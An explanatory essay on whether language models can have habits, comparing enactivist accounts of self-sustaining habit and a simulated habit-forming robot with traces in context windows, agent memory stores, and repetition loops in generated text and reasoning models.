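# Can a language model have habits? Behavior sustained by its own traces in context windows and agent memory

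## What a language model rereads, and what enactivists call a habit

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The predictions depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so every conversation uses the same ones.

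People and animals form habits because doing something changes them. Driving the same road to work for ten years, for example, alters the driver's nervous system. Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, so where could a habit reside?

A language model's behavior can leave lasting traces in two places, and those traces can affect what the system does next. One is the context window, the text the model is processing, which includes what it has just written. The other is agent memory, the files or database records that some systems write to and consult later. Whether a trace could amount to a habit depends on what a habit is, and enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind, has an unusually demanding account of that.

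### One word at a time

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, generates text. Software first splits the input "Elephants don't play" into five tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers, and these lists pass through 96 successive blocks of computation, which relate the tokens to one another. The last block produces a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities. If it picks "chess", it adds the word to the end of the text and repeats the whole procedure on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or the text reaches its maximum length.

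In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ( · | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where the x's are the tokens so far, θ stands for the weights, and the sign ~ means "drawn at random from". θ is the same at every step. Only the list of tokens to the right of the bar grows. (In practice the software saves intermediate results for the earlier tokens, which makes each step much cheaper. Those saved numbers follow from the text and the weights, so throwing them away and recomputing them would lose nothing.)

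Chance affects which word the model draws, but once "chess" is in the text, every later step computes with it, much as if a user had typed it.

Barandiaran and Almendros stress that processing leaves no trace inside the model. Only its past outputs carry over, and they come back as input. They compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also suggest that readers ask ChatGPT to think of a number and keep it secret, which a model cannot do unless it writes the number down. Many newer models write preliminary reasoning before they answer and could record the number there, but it remains available only if that reasoning stays in the text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the company's software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation on its older models and keeps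 it by default on most of its recent ones.

The context window is the text a language model can read when it produces its next word, including its own earlier output. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. The largest that Anthropic now offers hold a million, and in a conversation they fill up with the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of any tools it has used. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. When the window is full, some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first. Others use compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the session can continue. A trace may well come through compaction in altered form. For example, the summary may keep an early decision but lose its exact wording.

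### Records that outlast the session

A new session begins without the text of the old one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, says that separate memory is still worth having even though context windows have become so large. A longer window lets the model use more text at once, but it doesn't keep anything between sessions or select what matters from months of history. Agents, which are language models connected to tools for carrying out tasks, therefore often have a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model that the agent writes to and later reads back into its context window.

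*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the life cycle of a stored record. The system first makes the record from raw material, for instance by summarizing a conversation. It may then merge duplicates, resolve contradictions between entries or give old entries less weight. Later it retrieves the record by choosing it from the store and placing it in the context window. Over time it combines some records into more general ones and discards others.

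Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software represents the present task and each stored record as lists of numbers, and picks the few records whose numbers lie closest to those of the task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, put the arrangement in one formula:

yₜ ~ f_θ( φ(oₜ, sₜ) ⊕ ψ(Mₜ; qₜ) )

Here yₜ is the agent's output at step t, and φ(oₜ, sₜ) represents what the agent observes and any other information about its state. Mₜ is the memory store, qₜ is the query, and ψ is the retrieval it triggers. The sign ⊕ combines φ(oₜ, sₜ) with what is retrieved, often by putting the retrieved text into the prompt. The weights θ are constant in the formula. Jiang and colleagues point out that memory changes behavior only through ψ. After acting, the agent may write to the store, so Mₜ₊₁ can differ from Mₜ.

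An agent that rereads its own notes can enter a loop. Suppose it gets a failing program to run by reinstalling a software library, and notes this down. A week later it meets a similar fault, retrieves the note, reinstalls the library and writes a second note. Now two notes record the same fix. A note that is never retrieved has no influence on the agent, however long it stays on disk.

Engineers take much of their vocabulary for model memory from psychology, including the terms "episodic memory" and "procedural memory". Han and colleagues warn that these terms are not evidence that a model's memory works like a person's. They also cover methods that store new information by changing the model's weights. With these methods, a habit could form in the weights, roughly as it does in a brain, and there would be no puzzle about where the habit is located.

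### Autonomy, and a bacterium that swims toward sugar

Enactivism takes its name from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains that enactivists look to living things to understand minds. They regard perceiving, remembering and even abstract thought as activities of a whole organism in continuous exchange with its surroundings, and they reject the view that a mind is fundamentally a processor of information about a world already laid out for it. One of their favorite images is a path that forms as someone walks it.

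A language model is far from what enactivism was designed to describe, and Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that such models are not autonomous agents. Still, the enactive account of habit concerns how a process is organized, and enactivist philosophers have already looked for that organization in a simulated robot.

The basic concept is autonomy. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it runs without supervision, but enactivists mean something much stronger. Barandiaran and Almendros explain it with a bacterium that moves toward higher concentrations of sugar. Its metabolism makes the bacterium's components, including the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water, and the membrane keeps the metabolism together. Every process in this network depends on others in it, a property enactivists call operational closure.

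A system with closure still depends on its surroundings, as the bacterium depends on the sugar it takes in, and the system's boundary can shift. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes insects and spiders that carry air bubbles under water in the hairs on their abdomens. The bubble works as an external gill, and while the animal is submerged, the bubble is part of the network that keeps it alive. The example is relevant to whether a file on a disk can be part of such a system.

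A bacterium is also precarious. A process is precarious if it breaks down unless its own activity keeps renewing it. A stone lasts without doing anything, but if a bacterium's metabolism stops, its membrane soon breaks down.

Enactivists derive norms from precariousness. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism runs on sugar, and a substance that dissolves its membrane is bad for it. These are intrinsic norms, standards of better and worse that come from what a system needs in order to continue, not from a designer or user. A thermostat's right temperature, by contrast, is chosen by the person who sets the dial, and the thermostat lasts equally well in a cold room. When the bacterium swims up the gradient, it regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to its intrinsic norms, which is why enactivists are willing to call the swimming an action.

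### Two ideas of habit

In the behaviorist psychology of the early twentieth century, a habit was a link between a stimulus and a response that made the response likely when the stimulus occurred. Edward Thorndike's Law of Exercise holds that this link strengthens with how often, how vigorously and how long the two occur together. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, find a similar view in current psychology and neuroscience, where a habit is a rigid pattern that a familiar cue sets off without deliberation. The standard example is a rat that lacks salt but still takes its usual route instead of the one that leads to the saltiest water.

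By this measure a language model has many habits. For example, it is likely to complete "Elephants don't play" with "chess". But this tendency came from training and doesn't depend on the model having acted on it since. A model left switched off for a year will complete the phrase with the same probabilities as before.

The enactive habit is instead a "self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination", a regular way in which what a creature senses and how it moves fit together. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) takes this definition from Barandiaran's 2008 doctoral thesis. The pattern becomes a habit when its stability and that of the mechanism generating it come to depend on each other. Egbert and Barandiaran add that the more often the pattern occurs, the more likely it is to recur.

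Some enactivists compare a habit to a footpath across a meadow. People walk where the grass is thin, which keeps it thin, so more people walk there. If everyone stopped, the grass would grow back over the path. The phenomenon therefore includes both the bare earth and the walking that maintains it. Egbert and Barandiaran likewise say that their robot's habit includes both the marks that past behavior has left in its controller and the repeated performance that renews them. For an agent with a memory store, this means that a file could be at most part of a habit.

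The enactive account shares with Thorndike's the idea that exercise strengthens a habit, and Egbert and Barandiaran credit him with perhaps the first scientific statement of that idea. The enactive account leaves out the ready-made list of stimuli and responses, and adds that the habit would perish without exercise.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a habit as a network of processes spanning the nervous system, the rest of the body and the creature's interactions with its surroundings, which together produce patterns of behavior. They call the network "adaptive, precarious, and self-sustaining", deliberately recalling the bacterium. On their view, a habit is a smaller self-sustaining thing inside a creature that already sustains itself, and it can be a source of norms in its own right.

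Metabolism is not enough because survival leaves most behavior undecided. An animal may have several equally good ways of getting food, yet it will usually settle on one and stick to it. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also cite experiments that distort people's vision. The distortion does not directly threaten anyone's metabolism, but it disrupts established ways of perceiving and moving. If things are going badly for the person at that moment, it is by some standard other than bodily survival, and enactivists conclude that the disrupted habits supply that standard.

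If whatever keeps a habit going is good by the habit's own standard, then a heavy smoker's habit is a good one by that standard, and it becomes hard to say what a bad habit is. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese reply that a person's habits form a network. They imagine Alice, a professional cellist who also climbs mountains. If she injures her hand on a hard climb, she can't rehearse, so climbing can be bad for her playing, but that doesn't yet make it a bad habit. It would become one if it consistently pushed aside other things that the situation called for. The standard for the person is how well the whole network of habits holds together, and one habit can thrive while damaging that network, so what is good for a pattern isn't always good for the system that carries it.

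### Five tests

These definitions yield five tests that one can put to a trace in a context window or a memory store.

1. Reinforcement. Performing the pattern strengthens whatever produces it. Mere repetition is too little: a clock strikes every hour, and striking does nothing to make it strike again. For a language model, the thing to find out is whether a pattern is more probable after the model has produced it than it was before.

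2. Decay. The support fades if the pattern goes unperformed. Egbert and Barandiaran's comparison is with the convection cells that form in a fluid over a source of heat and vanish when the heat is gone. An expiry date does not satisfy this test, because a record that the software deletes after thirty days disappears no matter how often the agent has acted on it.

3. Loop through the world. The pattern sustains itself by way of an environment, as the footpath does by way of grass. Egbert and Barandiaran hold that the conditions for a habit's existence reach beyond the controller into body and surroundings. A model that rereads its own words satisfies this only in a thin sense, since the words come back just as it wrote them. An agent that changes a file and then has to deal with the result has more of a world to go through.

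4. Recovery. The pattern returns after a disturbance. Egbert and Barandiaran picked up their robot, so to speak, and put it down elsewhere, and it went back to what it had been doing. This is weaker than what enactivists call adaptivity, the capacity of a system to regulate itself with respect to the limits within which it can survive. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom, and it regulates nothing.

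5. Norm. The pattern sets a standard of better and worse for the system, and does so as one member of a network of habits that support and restrain each other.

The list is an interpretation of these sources. None of them sets it out as a checklist, and they weigh its items differently, so a trace might count as a habit under one account and not under another. For the purposes of their model, Egbert and Barandiaran call any pattern of behavior a habit if repetition reinforces it, which is only the first test. Their discussion then relies heavily on decay and on the loop through the environment. They are relaxed about recovery, since some of the robot's habits eventually drift into other habits, and they leave open whether genuine agency requires a whole community of habits or just one. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese include adaptivity in their definition, and their argument rests mostly on the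 network, because without it they could not tell a bad habit from a good one. Not all enactivists start from self-maintenance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes later varieties of enactivism that set aside or dispute assumptions of the original, and their proponents may see no reason to require the fifth test in this form.

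## A simulated robot whose habits keep themselves going

Egbert and Barandiaran built a mathematical counterpart to the footpath in the meadow. In their simulated robot, the controller corresponds to the grass. Every path the robot takes leaves marks in the controller that make a similar path more likely later. The researchers call this controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, where "iterant" means that repetition deepens the marks.

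The paths run through a space of sensor readings and motor settings, not through the room. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, this space is a graph with the sensor reading on one axis and the motor speed on the other, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The robot's sensorimotor state at any moment is a point on the graph, and the point traces a curve as the robot moves. A robot with two sensors and two motors needs four axes. The controller directly sets only the motors. The sensor readings depend on where the robot is and which way it faces, so the shape of the curve also depends on the robot's environment.

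### Nodes and their weights

As the robot moves, the controller stores records called nodes. Each node holds the sensorimotor state at that moment, the direction and speed at which the state was changing, and a number called the weight, which starts at 0. The controller adds a node only where nearby nodes are few or weak. A new node doesn't affect the motors for its first 10 time units, because otherwise the robot would mostly copy what it had been doing a moment earlier.

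How much a node matters depends partly on how close the robot's present state is to the stored one. Egbert and Barandiaran measure closeness as

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000r²))

where r is the distance between the two states. The value of d is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node's state. It falls to 0.1 at a distance of about 0.054, and at a distance of 0.1 it is already below one ten-thousandth, so each node covers a small neighborhood.

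The weight w matters as well, through an influence factor:

ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025w))

This value is 1 for a new node, rises toward 2 as the weight grows, and falls toward 0 as the weight becomes more negative.

The controller steers the robot by averaging the nodes' contributions, each weighted by the product of d and ω. One part of each contribution repeats the motor change the node recorded. The other pulls the state sideways toward the node, which tends to bring the robot back to the familiar path if it has strayed a little.

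The weights themselves change by a short rule:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The −1 wears down every node at the same steady rate, and the second term builds up the nodes near the robot's present state. A node gains 9 units of weight per time unit while the robot is exactly at its state, and loses 1 per time unit while the robot is far away. Gain and loss balance at d = 0.1, so a node holds its weight only if d averages 0.1 over time. Roughly, the robot has to spend a tenth of its time right at that state, or a larger share of its time close by. On a loop that takes 12 time units, that comes to 1.2 time units per lap. A node that never gets a visit fades like this:

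| Time units without a visit | Weight | Influence factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | −100 | 0.88 |
| 440 | −440 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | −2,000 | 0.01 |

A habit can outlast its nodes. On a long loop, the robot may spend too little time near any one node to maintain that node's weight. As the nodes along the loop weaken, the controller adds new ones there, which record the same movement because the robot is still going around the loop. Similarly, a bacterium's membrane persists while its molecules are replaced.

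If a badly faded node is the only one near the robot's present state, it affects the motors as strongly as it did when it was new, because its influence factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average and cancels out. Fading makes a difference only when stronger nodes are also nearby. A habit could therefore lie unused in a region of the space that the robot had stopped entering, and start up again when the robot came back. This means the equations don't quite support Egbert and Barandiaran's statement that without re-enactment all patterns eventually cease to exist.

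### Swinging, seeking and circling

In the simplest experiment, the robot moves along a line with a light at the origin, starting 2.5 units to one side of the light. For the first 20 time units, a training program drives the motor, and the robot swings back and forth between 1.5 and 3.5 units from the light. One full swing takes about 12.6 time units, so the training covers just over one and a half swings. The controller then takes over, and the robot keeps swinging at about the same distance, amplitude and frequency. At time 35, the experimenters put it back at its starting point, and it soon returns to the trained swing.

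This is good evidence that the controller can copy a movement and return to it, but it hardly shows that the habit keeps itself going, because even a node that was not visited for 35 time units would keep about 95% of its influence.

The controller can't learn some movements. Egbert and Barandiaran give the example of a robot that oscillates in front of the light at one amplitude for ten seconds and at another for the next ten. The change depends only on time, and nothing in the sensorimotor state indicates when to make it. They suggest that the controller would need an extra variable for the passage of time.

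The second robot has two wheels and two directional light sensors. It moves in a square arena, and when it leaves by one edge, it re-enters by the opposite one. For 100 time units, a training program makes it seek or avoid the light. One light-seeking program slows each wheel when the sensor on the same side gets brighter, so the robot turns toward the light and stops near it. Another does the same but adds a wiggle. The avoidance program connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so the robot turns away. Every 50 time units, during training and afterward, the experimenters move the robot to a random place and set its motors to random speeds.

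After training, the light-seekers kept approaching the light, the wiggler kept wiggling, and the avoider tended to keep its distance. The behavior lasted longer than a node remains effective without being visited. Egbert and Barandiaran regard this as the model's first clear case of a habit. They explain that the nodes steer the robot back to the states where they lie, which restores the nodes' weight.

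The explanation follows from the equations and is probably right. The experiment would have been stronger with a comparison robot whose visits did not restore any weight. Some of the persistence might have remained in that robot, because a faded node still controls the motors when no other node competes with it.

The third experiment has no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the controller with 5,000 nodes laid along 100 random walks through the four-dimensional space, then repeatedly released the robot from random starting points for 100 time units. They sorted the paths from the last 25 time units of each trial by eye and found five groups. In all five, the robot stayed within a fixed range of distances from the light. In one, it circled the light in a square with rounded corners. That shape came from the combination of the random nodes, the robot's body and the position of the light,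 without anyone specifying it. Other random sets of nodes produced robots that kept away from the light, or that had some habits of each kind.

Some habits renewed themselves for a while but eventually brought about their own end. One robot turned in tight loops that each brought it slightly closer to the light, until it entered a region where other nodes took over and its behavior changed. For this reason, Egbert and Barandiaran do not equate habits with attractors, which are states or cycles that a process settles into from many starting points.

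### Robots that see and robots that hear

A follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), changed the rule for fading. A node now has its full influence while its weight is above zero and none after that. Where no working node is near, the motors move at random. With this change, a lapsed habit disappears, which the averaging in the earlier version could prevent.

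The study tested whether the kind of sensor a robot has affects the habits it forms. All the robots shared an arena with a source that moved in a circle, slowing to a stop once per lap. They had the same controllers but different sensors. "Visual" robots had two sensors that responded most strongly when they were close to the source and facing it. The two sensors on "auditory" robots responded to how fast the source was approaching or receding, much as the pitch of a siren changes when it passes.

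Across 50 runs of each kind, robots with the same sensors had more similar motor activity than robots with different sensors (p = 0.011). Random motor activity would not have depended on the sensors, so the result supports the claim that the world helps to select which habits last. A movement becomes a habit only if it brings the robot back to similar sensor readings, and which movements do that depends on whether the robot has an eye or an ear. One visual and one auditory robot both learned to circle the source at a similar distance, but their sensor readings and motor speeds followed quite different patterns.

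The study also followed one visual robot closely. It formed a habit at around time 250, dropped it for about a thousand time units, and then briefly took it up again. Those few repetitions kept the nodes going until near the end of the run. A habit can apparently survive a long break if the robot returns to it before the weights run out. However, this run was chosen from ten for its variety and its return to an earlier habit. Some of the other robots quickly settled into one pattern and kept to it.

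### Controllers that replay sequences

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese argued in 2020 that robots of this kind are too minimal to model intelligent behavior, and that an artificial agent would need to develop an increasingly complex network of habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) takes a step in that direction with a controller made up of a network of units, each responsible for one act in a sequence. In the paper's running example of bouncing a basketball, one unit would push the ball down, another would get the hand ready and a third would receive the ball.

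Each unit stores the paths that the robot's state took earlier, as a string of nodes 0.1 time units apart. To choose a movement, it finds the stored node that best matches both the present state and the direction in which the state is changing, then repeats the movement from that occasion with a small correction. Software that retrieves an agent's notes by similarity works in much the same way. When no stored node is close enough, the movement is random. The controller later reinforces or inhibits the stored path, depending on whether it left the robot in a position from which the next act could succeed.

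This gives the robot something like a standard for its acts, since a push is good if it makes the next part of the bounce possible. A robot with such a controller learned to tell objects apart in a standard laboratory task without a separate score for success. But the designers had laid out the network of acts in advance.

Forgetting works differently here because each unit has room for a fixed number of nodes and deletes old ones to make space for new ones. A path disappears after the unit has stored enough others, so a unit that never runs loses nothing. In *Sensorimotor Intelligence and Habits in Simulated Artificial Agents*, Woolford (2023) reports on three habit-based controllers and concludes that a robot can adapt by maintaining its own sensorimotor structures, without aiming at any particular result. Woolford describes this as groundwork for behavior that means something to the agent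 itself, but does not claim that such behavior already exists.

### The robot and the five tests

Egbert and Barandiaran's robot passes the test of reinforcement almost by definition, because visiting a sensorimotor state raises the weight of the nodes there, and heavier nodes have more influence on what the robot does the next time it comes near. But the controller reinforces only individual states. Whether those states form a pattern that leads back to itself depends on everything else, including the room.

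The 2022 version fully meets the decay criterion. The original meets it as long as there is competition, which a robot that keeps moving through varied surroundings will usually provide.

The sensor study is the best evidence for a feedback loop that runs through the environment. Egbert and Barandiaran also ran the controller with two motors and no sensors, mainly to show how the nodes work. They drove the motors through a repeating cycle and later set them to random values, after which the motors returned to the cycle. This shows that a pattern can reinforce itself and recover from a disturbance without an environment.

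The robot returns to its swing because the nodes pull it toward familiar states. This recovery falls short of adaptivity because the controller doesn't track how close a habit is to dying out, and the nodes pull no harder when it is. Egbert and Barandiaran allow that some habits may survive changed conditions better than others, but they left that question for later work.

It has proved hard to build a machine that produces and maintains its own body, and *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) presents robots like these as a way around that difficulty. If a machine's patterns of behavior sustain themselves instead, they might ground values and goals much as metabolism does in an organism. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* contrasts such robots with a self-driving car that takes someone to a restaurant. The passenger needs dinner, but the car has no stake in whether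 they get it. On this view, a habit-forming robot does have a problem of its own, because a habit that isn't performed will disappear.

But the only standard this yields is that the habit should continue. The robot's habits do affect each other. For example, a habit that keeps the robot away from the light prevents any habit that needs bright light from forming. But the robot has no reason to prefer one mix of habits to another. The 2022 study describes keeping the whole network alive as a problem for further research, and without that, nothing in the robot corresponds to the cellist giving up climbing to protect her hands. The robot meets the first half of the fifth test only weakly and doesn't meet the second half.

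### Having a habit or modeling one

The robot's habits fade because its designers put a −1 in an equation. Does that disqualify them?

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, distinguish a model from an instantiation. An instantiation is a real member of the class being studied, while a model can help explain that class even if it is very unlike its members. Di Paolo and Iizuka also hold that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system cannot regenerate itself, it can only follow the laws in its design, however lifelike it looks.

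In one of their simulations, Di Paolo and Iizuka used an agent that caught falling circles and avoided diamonds, or the reverse, depending on an external signal. They then added a small oscillating circuit that generated the signal inside the agent, which now seemed to choose its own goals, even capriciously. They reject this as autonomy because the circuit could just as well have controlled the agent remotely from another room. The circuit was part of the agent only because the designers had drawn the boundary that way.

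The habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's third experiment do better in this respect, because no designer decided which nodes would belong to them. Certain nodes belong to the rounded square because going around the square keeps renewing them and they keep the robot going around it. Di Paolo and Iizuka recommend this kind of design, in which the engineer sets up conditions and lets an identity form by itself.

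The habits that form still depend on the conditions. Egbert and Zarco (2019), in *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, varied the random movements a simple robot used to explore its surroundings before its habits formed. Depending on the settings, the robot ended up staying still, changing steadily in one direction or oscillating. They suggest that evolution could tune such settings in animals to favor habits that help them survive. In the simulation, the experimenters choose the settings, and the robot's survival does not depend on them.

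In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) study precariousness in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their example is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. They distinguish three types of fragility, according to what is hardwired into a system and what emerges and would fall apart without upkeep. By this distinction, the robot's sensors, wheels and rule for the weights are hardwired, while its particular habits are emergent and can be lost.

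A habit can therefore depend on being performed even though its fading comes from outside it, just as a footpath needs walkers even though it doesn't make the grass regrow. The −1 differs from an expiry date because performing the habit offsets it.

A harder objection is that if the designers removed the −1, the nodes would stay and the habits would last without being performed. The numbers in the robot's controller run down only because a program keeps subtracting from them, while a dead bacterium's parts run down on their own. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their model has no thermodynamics and that its habits are dissipative only in a mathematical sense.

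Whether the simulated robot has habits depends on what a habit is. Chess played on a screen is real chess, because chess consists of moves and rules, but a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. If a habit is a way in which processes support one another, the robot has simple habits in a simulated world. If a habit also requires material that would decay on its own, the robot only models one, and so would any agent whose stored records fade because an engineer programmed them to.

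## Repetition loops in generated text

A language model sometimes writes the same words repeatedly until software cuts it off. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) reports that OvisOCR2, a model that transcribes scanned pages, wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times when given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal. It stopped only at its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models given a blank page wrote the same sentence once and stopped.

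All four models started in the same odd way, but only one kept going. Its loop is a little like the simulated robot's circling around its light, except that the marks the model leaves are the copies in its context window.

### How each copy makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect. They pasted copies of a sentence one after another into a model's context window and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. Their measure is the average

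TP_N = (1/L) × Σ p_θ( x_l | N copies of the sentence, x₁, …, x_(l−1) )

where L is the number of tokens in the sentence, x_l is the l-th of them, and the sum runs over all L. For the sentence "I love oranges", one of the terms is the probability of "oranges" after N complete copies and the words "I love". TP₀ is the average when the sentence appears for the first time.

They tested a model with 750 million weights on 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, with up to 100 copies of each. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than before. The average token probability then rose almost steadily with the number of copies until it leveled off. This self-reinforcement effect was weaker for the random strings and stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model that always picks the most probable token writes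 such probable sentences, so its own output is especially likely to set off a loop.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found that in larger models, with up to 65 billion weights, even random strings reached a probability close to 1 when repeated. They suggest that the difference comes from the size of the models and their training text. To find the smallest unit that repetition can reinforce, they repeated a random sentence but replaced all but a few tokens in each copy with new random ones. One shared token was enough to start the effect. When they kept two neighboring tokens, the probability that the second would follow the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When they kept two tokens with others in between, it rose to only about 0.2, regardless of how many tokens separated them.

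A loop continues only if the model repeats every token, so a high average probability per token doesn't guarantee a long loop. If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another full copy is only 0.35. At 0.99 per token, it is 0.90.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, give the rule for a whole loop. If Q_j is the chance of one more full copy when the text already contains j copies, the chance of m more in a row is

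Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1)

where k is the number of copies at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of another copy rises from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Five copies in a row then have a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.12. If the chance stayed at 0.3, the probability would be 0.002, some fifty times lower. The two cases differ even more after that. At a constant 0.95, the model writes 19 more copies on average before it deviates, while at 0.3 it writes less than half a copy.

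Chen and Wang also gave eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, sentences repeated up to 200 times. The probability of the loop's next token had little room to rise once it was near 1, but in most of the models the odds kept growing. After 200 copies, the median odds in favor of that token ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 66 million to 1 in another.

### Why models copy

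Attention heads in a language model carry information from earlier tokens to the present one. If the present token has occurred before, some of these heads, called induction heads, raise the probability of whatever followed it then. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the self-reinforcement effect to induction heads.

Copying earlier words is often a good way to predict the next one. Yan and colleagues counted words in the English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. An article that has named a river five times will probably name it again. Copying also helps a model follow examples in a prompt. When Yan and colleagues blanked out the questions and options in multiple-choice examples, the model still answered new questions with a letter from A to D, because every example had the same format.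 Agents can similarly copy whole actions from their own history.

But induction heads may not explain every loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting Pythia, a family of small open models, to produce the same repeated text. They gave a 1.4-billion-weight model the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable token. The continuation fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they then built a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated phrase. The model continued both prompts with the same words.

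The two loops looked different inside the model. After ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start, and most attention heads pushed slightly toward the loop. After the bare copies, the probability started low and climbed quickly, with a few heads contributing most of the push toward the loop and some pushing against it. Two heads were active in both conditions, but after ordinary text they peaked later, once the model had written a couple of copies itself. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that those copies had by then activated the copying mechanism, which would mean that a loop can begin for one reason and continue for another.

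### Reasoning models that get stuck

Such loops became less common as models improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

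All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, some of them very often:

| Comparison at low temperature | Share of responses that loop |
| --- | --- |
| OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion weights, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% and 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, and with 32 billion | 76% and 37% |
| OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion weights, on hard problems and on easy ones | 51% and 13% |

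The first row is the most informative because OpenThinker3 learned from reasoning that QwQ-32B had written. If OpenThinker3 reproduced QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute its extra looping to errors in learning, and they describe two ways such errors lead to loops.

The first is that a useful step can be harder to learn than a useless one. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back to the beginning with probability 0.3. The student has learned how to go back but not which of five possible next steps is right, so it divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable single action, and at temperature 0 the student always goes back. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student divides the remaining probability equally among n next steps,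 each step gets (1 − p)/n, and going back is the most probable action when n > (1 − p)/p.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like puzzle with these probabilities. At temperature 0, it often went back and forth between the start and the first junction. It solved 5% of the puzzles, while guessing would have solved 20%. They saw similar loops in OpenThinker3. On a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, it kept repeating how to form such a word. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made substantial progress.

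The second way requires only small errors, as long as they recur. In another version of the puzzle, all five paths were equally good guesses, and the walker could try again after a wrong one. The trained model slightly favored one or two paths, and tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0, it took its most frequent path almost 12 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles. At the higher temperatures, it solved about 99%. On a problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3 similarly made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

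A model can repeat a loop without each pass making the next more likely. The model's second choice at the junction was also often the same from one visit to the next, even though it never took that path at temperature 0, so having taken a path before can't be the whole reason for favoring it. In the first puzzle, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant however long the model had been looping.

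That changed when Pipis and colleagues added looping examples to the training data, at a rate of one in every thousand. The probability of going back then climbed toward 1 as a loop went on. They see the same rise in real reasoning models and call it a catalyst, because it makes a loop harder to leave regardless of what started it. In real models, the rise may come from a few training documents that repeat the same text many times.

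### What starts a loop and what sustains it

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often repeat their ideas before they repeat their exact words. The sentences still differ, but the model's internal state keeps returning to the same few regions. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a new attempt, become unusually frequent. A detector that monitored the internal state caught between 64% and 76% of loops, depending on the model, typically more than a thousand tokens before the exact repetition began. It also raised an alarm in roughly a quarter to a third of the responses that never looped, so repeating ideas for a while doesn't always lead to a loop.

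Loops of digits usually start differently. A model working out a long decimal may need to write many zeros. Those zeros soon make up most of the recent text, and the model keeps writing more.

Both kinds of loop persist in much the same way once they start. The model attends mainly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When copies fill the recent text, the model has little else to base its predictions on, and the copies attract still more attention as it adds to them. Duan and colleagues describe the result as a nearly inescapable attractor.

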